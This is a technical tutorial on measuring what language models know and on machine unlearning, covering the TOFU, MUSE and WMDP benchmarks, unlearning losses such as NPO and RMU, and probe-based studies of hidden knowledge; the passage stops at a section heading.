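# Measuring what a language model knows and how unlearning changes it

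## Language models, stored facts and unlearning

A large language model is a neural network that computes how a piece of text is likely to continue. Developers train it on very large collections of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behavior) until it gives high probability to the words that come next. The trained model can answer questions about people, books and events that appeared in the text. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove some of that knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), the field grew out of privacy regulation and now also covers copyright, security and bias.

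Testing whether unlearning has worked requires measuring what the model knows. Asking the model questions is not enough, because a model can store a fact that it does not state.

### One question, followed through a model

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to generate biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Because no real document mentions these people, researchers know exactly which text a model learned about them from. For example, one question in the collection is about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro, one of the fictitious authors, mainly writes, and the correct answer is historical fiction.

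Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on these biographies, that is, continued its training on this small, specific body of text. When a user types the question, a program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses a small Llama model with 16 layers in its experiments, which computes 16 hidden states for each token in the question. For the model to answer correctly, its weights must connect the name "Carmen Montenegro" with the genre at some point in this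 process.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $x$ is the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, then

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. To take invented numbers, suppose the model has reached the point in its answer where the genre comes next, that "Historical" has a logit of 5, "Romance" 3 and "Science" 1, and that everything else is negligible. The probabilities are then about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 10 to every logit would leave them exactly as they were, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

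The model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is therefore a product, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i}),$$

with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer and $y^{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th. Products of this kind shrink quickly as answers get longer. Maini and colleagues correct for length by raising the product to the power $1/|y|$, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

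Even then, the number can be misleading. The stored answer is a full sentence stating that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction. Nearly all of it repeats the question, and only a token or two give the genre, so a model could score well on the whole sentence despite being unable to predict the genre.

Expressed knowledge is whatever one can measure from a model's output probabilities and its answers. Encoded knowledge is whatever one can read from its hidden states or weights, whether or not it ever reaches the output. To see how they come apart, imagine an edit to the very end of the model that lowers the logit of "Historical" whenever Montenegro's name appears in the question. The answer changes, perhaps to "Romance". Every hidden state in the earlier layers is the same as before, and if those states carried the genre, they still carry it. An edit like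 this is suppression: it stops the knowledge from being expressed. Erasure would remove the knowledge from the model altogether. Dorna and colleagues describe the practical difficulty in these terms: when a model fails to produce a fact, an observer cannot easily tell whether the fact is gone or the model has merely withheld it. (A formal definition of knowledge, based on how a model ranks possible answers, comes in the next section.)

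A correct guess can also be mistaken for knowledge. A model that never saw the biography would still give "Historical" some probability, since historical fiction is a common genre, and would sometimes guess correctly. The unlearning task therefore needs a standard of comparison, because a model that lacks a fact can still give the right answer a probability above zero.

### The task and the reasons for it

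Unlearning starts from an original model trained on a dataset $D$. Developers divide $D$ into a forget set $D_F$, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set $D_R$, which is everything else. An unlearning method takes the original model and returns an unlearned model. The standard for comparison is a retain-only model, trained only on $D_R$. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states the goal that any measure $m$, applied to any body of text, should give about the same result on the unlearned model as on the retain-only model.

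Whether an unlearning method meets the standard depends on which measures are used for $m$. If they cover only answers and output probabilities, a method that perfectly suppresses the forget set meets it. If they also cover hidden states or how the model responds to further training, suppression can fail where erasure would pass. The definition in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) requires the model to "behave" as if it had never trained on the forget set, a word that leaves open which measures should count.

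Training the retain-only model and using it in place of the original would be exact unlearning, but for large models this takes too much compute, especially if deletion requests keep arriving. Earlier researchers looked for exact methods that need less compute, such as SISA training, which splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. Lizzo and Heck judge such schemes impractical for a model that is already trained and deployed. The alternative is approximate unlearning, which usually means briefly fine-tuning the original model with a specially designed loss function. Researchers still use the retain-only model for comparison in experiments small enough for them to train one.

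The first motive for unlearning was privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model may have memorized some of it. Maini and colleagues have in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Another motive is copyright, since a model may reproduce passages from books or news articles whose owners never agreed to the training. The third is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as information that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers usually guard against this by training models to refuse, but users can get around refusals with adversarial prompts ("jailbreaks"). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model would be safer even when jailbroken, because the knowledge would no longer be there to extract.

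That argument applies only if unlearning erases knowledge rather than suppressing it. Reliable suppression might satisfy a publisher who objects to a chatbot printing a novel. But for dangerous knowledge, especially in models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, suppression may offer no more protection than training the model to refuse.

### Loss functions that act on the output

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, and the formula for that number, the loss function, determines how the weights change. Below, $\pi_\theta$ is the model during unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original model, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the question-answer pairs $(x,y)$ in the forget set and the retain set.

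Gradient ascent simply runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

which pushes down the probability of every token in the answer about Montenegro, including the tokens that merely repeat the question. The trouble is that the loss has no floor. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, and the pressure on the weights does not let up. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own logit is $1-p$. In ordinary training this factor fades as the model learns the token. In gradient ascent it grows towards 1 as the token disappears, so the push is hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving. Zhang and colleagues trace to this the failure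 they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities along with the forget set. There is also no control over where the lost probability goes. Yang and colleagues point out that the loss constrains only the target tokens, leaving the rest of the vocabulary to absorb the difference in any way at all, whether as a plausible falsehood or as gibberish.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

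$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_R[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The added term pulls the model back towards correct answers about the authors it should remember, but it does not bound the forget term, which can still fall without limit and eventually outweigh the added term.

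Negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses the missing floor. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers use to train models on human judgments. DPO works with pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

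Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the original model, faster than the rejected response does. NPO treats the forget-set answer as a rejected response with no preferred partner. Dropping the $y_w$ term (and doubling the constant in front) leaves

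$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin with the same step. The factor shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Lee and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, a 20-token answer whose every token has become ten times less likely has $r = 10^{-20}$ and a factor of about 0.02, so training on that example almost stops changing the model. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers usually add the retain term from GradDiff. The point at which NPO's updates become small depends on the original model and on $\beta$. The formula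 does not include the retain-only model that unlearning is supposed to match.

*Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduced a variant, SimNPO, that does without the original model and corrects for the length of the answer. In the form that *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

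where $\gamma$ is a margin that researchers often set to zero and that makes forgetting more aggressive when they raise it. NPO starts with the same factor of 1 on every example, however well or badly the model had learned it. SimNPO pushes harder on answers to which the model currently gives a high probability per token, and less hard on those it barely knew. The price is that nothing in the forget loss holds the model near the original, so the retain term has to do all of that work.

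Another approach trains the model to decline to answer. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues replaced the true answer with one of 100 ways of saying "I don't know", then ran ordinary training on these refusals together with the retain set. They call this preference optimization, although the formula contains no preferences; its name in OpenUnlearning is IdkNLL. A related method, IdkDPO, uses the DPO loss above, with the refusal as $y_w$ and the true answer as $y_l$, plus a retain term. AltPO, also related, replaces the refusal with a plausible false fact.

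Among the output losses, those that train on refusals are most plainly connected with suppression. IdkNLL has no term for the true answer, so the genre loses probability only because "I don't know" takes its place at the start of the reply. IdkDPO does include the true answer, but its loss depends on the difference between the refusal and the answer, so a large enough rise in the refusal's probability can lower the loss while the answer's probability hardly changes. Neither loss trains the model to discard the connection between Montenegro and historical fiction.

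### A loss function that acts on hidden states

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues designed for hazardous knowledge, leaves the output out of the loss. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with NPO on exactly this point: NPO operates on output probabilities, RMU on internal representations. The method picks one layer $\ell$ and draws a random direction $u$, which stays the same throughout training. Writing $M_\theta(t)$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the corresponding state in the original model, the loss is

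$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in a text, $c$ sets how long the target vector is and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. The first term drives the hidden states for hazardous text towards a single, unusually long vector that has nothing to do with the text's content. Li and colleagues expected later layers to have difficulty processing such vectors. The second term holds the hidden states for ordinary text where they were.

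If the first term reached zero, every token of the forget text would have the same hidden state at layer $\ell$, and the layers above would receive no information to distinguish one question from another. In practice, training does not reach zero. Li and colleagues also update the weights of only three layers, $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, to save memory. The other layers keep their original weights and whatever information they stored. RMU therefore changes the model's internal states more than a refusal does, but its formula does not guarantee erasure. The experiments that look for residual knowledge (knowledge of the forget set still encoded after unlearning) come later.

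RMU also differs from the other methods in the text it needs. Li and colleagues used biology papers and computer-security documents related to the hazardous topics as the forget set, and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They did not include the test questions, reasoning that a real developer would want to remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples.

### TOFU: fictitious authors

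Researchers compare unlearning methods on shared benchmarks, each of which specifies the text to forget and the scores to report. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the collection that includes Carmen Montenegro, the de facto testbed for language models. TOFU has 20 question-answer pairs for each of its 200 authors, 4,000 in all. *ICCU* (2026) explains that because these authors don't appear in any model's pretraining data, researchers first fine-tune a model on the full collection and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. The retain-only model takes little compute to train here, because it is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

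The central score is the truth ratio. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data, so Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of the true answer and compare it with five false answers $\hat{y}$ built on the same template:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{y}} \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}|}}{\pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{1/|\tilde{y}|}}.$$

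For Montenegro, the paraphrase gives the primary literary genre as historical fiction, and one of the false answers gives romance. If the paraphrase has a length-corrected probability of 0.6 and the false answers average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5, and the model favors the true answer. The ratio can reveal a preference that never appears in the model's replies. The definition of the score varies between papers. Dorna and colleagues redefine it as the probability of the true paraphrase divided by the sum of the probabilities of the true and false answers, so a higher value means more knowledge rather than less.

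Forget quality compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on all forget-set questions with those of the retain-only model. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution. A low p-value means that the models are distinguishable, while a high one means only that the test detected no difference, not that none exists. The 1 percent split contains only 40 questions and the 10 percent split 400, so the same gap between models is harder to detect in the smaller split. A separate score, model utility, combines the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the truth ratio. Each is measured on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine numbers, so one very poor result greatly lowers the score.

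### MUSE: news, books and membership inference

MUSE uses real text instead of invented people. Its news part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, with about 0.8 million tokens in the forget set. In its books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is material from a fan encyclopedia about the series. This separation is demanding because the model has to forget the novels but keep the facts about them in the encyclopedia.

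Lee and colleagues set six criteria for evaluating unlearning. To test verbatim memorization, they give the model the opening of a passage and measure how far its continuation overlaps with the real one, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. To test knowledge memorization, they ask questions about the passage and score the answers with ROUGE. They use the same question-and-answer score on the retain set to measure whether the model remains useful. Two more criteria track how the other scores change as the forget set grows and as the model handles successive deletion requests. The last criterion is privacy leakage, which they measure using membership inference.

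Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from a model's behavior, whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual clue is the loss. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests a "member". MUSE uses a refinement, Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least likely tokens of a passage. It computes the AUROC for telling forget-set texts from similar texts the model never saw: the chance that the score ranks a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The privacy leakage score is then

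$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{retain-only}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{retain-only}}}.$$

The target is zero, and a method can miss it in either direction. If the model still assigns too high a probability to the forgotten passages, they look like training data. If the method has pushed their probability far below that of comparable unseen text, an observer can infer that someone removed them.

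### WMDP: hazardous topics

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that a model picked up in its general training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, and left out anything too sensitive to publish. The model is given a question with four options, and its answer is the option whose letter (A, B, C or D) has the highest logit. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. To check whether unlearning harms a model's other abilities, Li and colleagues also run MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

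They caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps of an attack. They reason that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge. This inference holds for a model that never had the knowledge, but it is weaker after unlearning. The score depends on the ranking of four logits at a single position, so a method that disturbed only this ranking would reduce accuracy to chance and leave everything else intact.

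Researchers also can't build a retain-only model here, because they would have to repeat the general training of a large model without the hazardous texts. They compare with chance, 25 percent, instead. Chance is a rough substitute, because a model with sound knowledge of ordinary biology could rule out some wrong options without having read the hazardous texts.

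## Defining knowledge by how a model ranks answers

The usual way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask one question and grade one reply. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust this test. The reply depends on the wording of the question and on the rule for choosing tokens. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, can miss a better answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply about Carmen Montenegro's genre can start with "Science" (probability 0.40) or "Historical" (0.35), and that "fiction" follows "Science" with probability 0.5 and "Historical" with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "science fiction", with a total probability of 0.20, although "historical fiction" has 0.315.

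A correct reply can also be misleading, because a model may answer that the Empire State Building is in "NYC" and then reject "New York City" when a user proposes it.

TOFU's truth ratio and WMDP's multiple-choice score both compare a right answer with several wrong ones instead of judging a single reply, but each scores the answers in one fixed way. Gekhman and colleagues turn this comparison into a general definition of knowledge that works with different scoring methods.

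### Counting correctly ranked pairs

The definition starts from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Carmen Montenegro, genre, historical fiction). Let $Q$ be the set of all phrasings of the question, $A$ the set of correct answers, including paraphrases, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong answers, which here means other genres. A scoring function $S(q,a)$ uses the model to give each answer $a$ to a question $q$ a number, and a higher number should mean that the answer is more likely to be correct. For one phrasing, the degree of knowledge is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the function ranks the right way:

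$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Averaging $K_q$ over the phrasings in $Q$ gives $K$, the model's knowledge of the fact according to $S$. Gekhman and colleagues also define a strict version, $K^*$, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every phrasing and 0 otherwise.

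Suppose the correct answers are "historical fiction" and "historical novels", and the wrong ones are "romance", "crime" and "science fiction". That makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. One scoring function ranks the answers, from highest to lowest, as historical fiction, romance, crime, science fiction, historical novels. The first correct answer ranks above all three wrong ones and the second above none, so $K_q = 3/6 = 0.5$. Another function ranks them as romance, historical fiction, historical novels, crime, science fiction. Each correct answer ranks above two wrong ones, so $K_q = 4/6$, or about 0.67. The second function scores higher even though it ranks a wrong answer first, because $K_q$ depends on the rank of every correct answer. (Gekhman and colleagues use these two orderings in an appendix but print 3/10 and 4/10, apparently counting all ten pairs among the five answers;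 their definition gives six.) If the first function ranked all six pairs correctly for a second phrasing of the question, the average over the two phrasings would be $K = (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$.

A scoring function that assigned numbers at random would get half of the pairs right on average, and all six right one time in ten. A model that never saw the biographies can also make good guesses, so unlearning should aim for the retain-only model's value of $K$ rather than zero or one half.

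$K_q$ is the AUROC of the scoring function within a single question. Researchers more often compute AUROC over a whole dataset, which also compares right answers to one question with wrong answers to another. The two can differ greatly. For example, a score that reflected only how familiar a question was would be similar for all the answers to that question. It could have a high AUROC across the dataset, because answers to familiar questions tend to be right, and still fail to rank the candidate answers to any single question.

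### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues divide scoring functions into two classes. External functions may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Internal functions may use anything the model computes on the way there, including hidden states. The classes correspond to expressed and encoded knowledge. (Energy, a score computed from the raw logits before softmax, fits neither class neatly, and the next section deals with it.) A model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ facts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ if some internal function $T$ beats every function in the class $\mathcal{E}$ of external ones:

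$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i;T) \;>\; \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(f_i;S) + \Delta,$$

where the margin $\Delta$ rules out differences that could be noise. Perfect suppression would lower $K$ for every external function and leave it unchanged for the best internal one. Erasure would bring both down to the level of the retain-only model.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, none of which had undergone unlearning. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added one greedy answer. They also added the true answer if the model had not produced it, which happened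 for 64 percent of the questions. A separate language model graded every answer, and its grades agreed with human annotation more than 99 percent of the time.

They tried three external scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer, $P(a \mid q)$, and the second is its length-normalized form, as in TOFU. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability the model assigned to the option "correct".

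The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the model's hidden state after a question and a candidate answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. Without that restriction, most right answers in the training data would come from questions the model knew, and most wrong answers from questions it didn't. The probe might then learn to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question instead of whether the candidate answer was right.

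The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the scores can disagree. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Candidate answer | Correct | $P(a \mid q)$ | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
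| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Sampling answers from Gemma would mostly produce "BMW". The probe ranks both correct answers first, so by this score the model has perfect knowledge of the fact (for this phrasing), though the margin is narrow, 0.080 against 0.065. But all the probe's values are below 0.5, so using 0.5 as a yes-or-no cutoff would reject the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

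The probe had a higher average $K$ than any of the external scores in all twelve combinations of the three models and four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap was 40 percent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise in $K$ from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was much smaller for Llama (14 percent) than for Gemma (57 percent) or Mistral (48 percent). In a smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5 percent.

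In 56 percent of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right. The researchers had added the true answer to these lists by hand, and for 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which include a probability below 0.01 for the true answer. Luck is an unlikely explanation. The questions about marriage had more than 200 candidates each, roughly 315,000 in total, and a random scorer would rank a single right answer above 200 wrong ones only about once in 200 attempts. A control with added wrong answers would strengthen the result. The true answer is the only candidate that comes from a database instead of the model, and the control would show how often the probe ranks first some other author's name that the model had also never produced.

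Even so, if a model can fail 1,000 times to state an answer that its hidden states favor, then repeated failure to state a fact after unlearning is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

### Objections to the comparison

The definition requires the internal score to beat every external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They dropped a fourth, which asked models to state their confidence as a number, after poor early results. P(True) did better than the two answer probabilities in every combination, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. Measured against the answer probabilities alone, Llama's gap would have appeared much larger. A better external score could shrink the gap for Gemma and Mistral in the same way.

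Other work on Llama-3-8B points in this direction. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of six models to predict whether each model's answers to trivia questions were correct, and compared them with the model's own stated confidence. For Llama-3-8B, asking the model after it had answered gave 78.9 percent accuracy, slightly more than the 75.9 percent from its best hidden states. For the older Llama-2-13B, stated confidence gave 59.9 percent and hidden states 67.9 percent. How much hidden states add to stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the model.

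*Inside-Out* did not let the model reason before judging an answer for any of its external scores. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a partly different team, compared models with reasoning on and off, using simple factual questions that need no deduction. It measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. With reasoning on, this chance nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with repeated copies of the sentence "Let me think.", its accuracy on that set still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. Giving the model a short list of these facts, without any statement that gave away the answer, recovered most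 of the gain with reasoning off.

Reasoning is part of a model's output, so a score that used it would still be external. *Thinking to Recall* did not rank candidate answers or compare reasoning with a probe, so it does not show how much of the 40 percent gap would remain with such a score. It does show that a model can reach answers through reasoning text alone that it almost never gives when asked directly.

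Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, make the same point with prompts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original article up to the word that completes the fact. They counted a fact as "encoded" if a model was right in more than half of its attempts, either at supplying the missing word or at answering a question placed after the same text. They measured this from outputs alone, so in the terms used here it is expressed knowledge under a very favorable prompt. To count a fact as known, they required the model to answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them asking for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro completed 95 to 98 percent of the facts in context but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In models designed to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40 to 65 percent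 of the facts that a model had completed in context but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems visible only from inside a model may instead need the right prompt.

The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labeled answers. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that it could not learn the test facts from these questions. No person, book or product appeared in both the training and test sets, and classifiers trained on the words alone scored 50 percent, no better than chance, on test pairs where the probe scored 64 percent. These checks rule out memorized answers, but labeled examples might help an external score just as much, for example if they were used to learn how to combine the two answer probabilities with P(True) or to fine-tune the model to judge answers.

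The boundary between the classes also has a mathematical problem. The logits at any position are a linear function of the rescaled last hidden state, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while a hidden state has only a few thousand numbers. The hidden state, except for its overall length, can therefore usually be recovered from the full list of next-token probabilities. This makes a linear probe on the last layer a function of the output probabilities, so it would count as external under a literal reading of the definition. The probes in *Inside-Out* were only slightly worse at the last layers than at the best ones, so much of the measured gap may reflect the difference between trained and untrained scores rather than between the inside of the model and its output.

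Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they tried only one internal function, and a better one might find more knowledge. That holds if the external scores stay fixed. But they used only three external scores, so they may also have understated expressed knowledge, which would make the gap between internal and expressed knowledge look larger than it is. The experiment shows that a function trained on hidden states ranks answers better than three common scores do, by amounts that vary greatly between models. It does not rule out that another external score could do as well.

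### Estimating knowledge from a name

A probe can also work without any candidate answers. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built one called KEEN that estimates how much a model knows about a person or thing from the way it processes the name. They give the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, and take the hidden states at the last token of the name from three neighboring layers, about three quarters of the way up. They rescale these states and average them into one vector $\mathbf{z}$. The estimate is

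$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{z}),$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ so that $f(\mathbf{z})$ matches the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. On entities the probe had not seen, its estimates correlated with the model's real accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. A second version, trained to predict how many claims in a generated biography would be true, reached 0.66 to 0.77. Popularity, measured by views of the entity's Wikipedia page, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the probe's estimates for those entities rose, while its estimates for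 others tended to fall.

A correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two thirds of the variation between entities unexplained. More importantly for unlearning, KEEN estimates only how much a model knows about an entity. It might indicate that a model knows a good deal about Montenegro, but it cannot indicate whether the model knows her genre. Because its training labels are the model's own graded answers, KEEN uses internal evidence to predict the knowledge a model expresses. It could still be useful after suppression if a probe trained on the original model kept predicting good answers about Montenegro while the unlearned model gave bad ones. A later section covers experiments with probes on unlearned models.

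In one variant, Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary, before training the probe. The correlations barely changed, which agrees with the point above that converting a hidden state into logits can preserve the information in it.

### Recall is not truth

A probe that reads a hidden state may not be detecting truth. Asked which city Barack Obama was born in, a model might answer "Chicago" instead of Honolulu because his name and Chicago occur together so often in its training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the model then processes the question in much the same way as when it recalls a true fact.

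They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for one fact about a named subject, and sorted the wrong answers by whether they depended on what the model had stored about the subject. To test this, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, between the subject's name and the rest of the prompt. They then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than they did on average for correct answers, the wrong answer counted as associated, meaning that it depended on the stored information. Otherwise it counted as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

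Probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors easily but from associated errors poorly. For Llama, a probe on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 with unassociated errors and 0.69 with associated ones. A KEEN-style probe on the subject's name had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.65. Using the answer's probability instead of a probe gave 0.86 and 0.49, and 0.49 is no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, regardless of whether the result is true.

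A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 on unassociated errors could owe most of its success to detecting obscure names. Such errors made up 94 percent of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, and page views alone separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The low figures for associated errors still show some signal of correctness, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above 0.5. Cheang and colleagues also selected these errors for their dependence on the subject, which guaranteed that they would resemble correct recall in at least that respect. They acknowledge this, but report that interventions on hidden states, which they had not used to sort the errors, led to the same conclusion.

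This conclusion is compatible with *Inside-Out* because the two experiments compare different things. Cheang and colleagues trained and tested probes across questions, where a classifier can easily come to rely on a general signal of recall that is misleading. Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question, trained only on questions the model could answer, and drew the wrong candidates from the model itself, so the list included misleading associations such as BMW and B58. Their design is safer for testing whether a particular fact survives unlearning. If an unlearning method has taught the model a plausible falsehood about Montenegro, as AltPO does, a probe for recall could respond to the falsehood just as it would to the original fact, whereas a ranking that includes both answers can distinguish them.

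### Standards from philosophy

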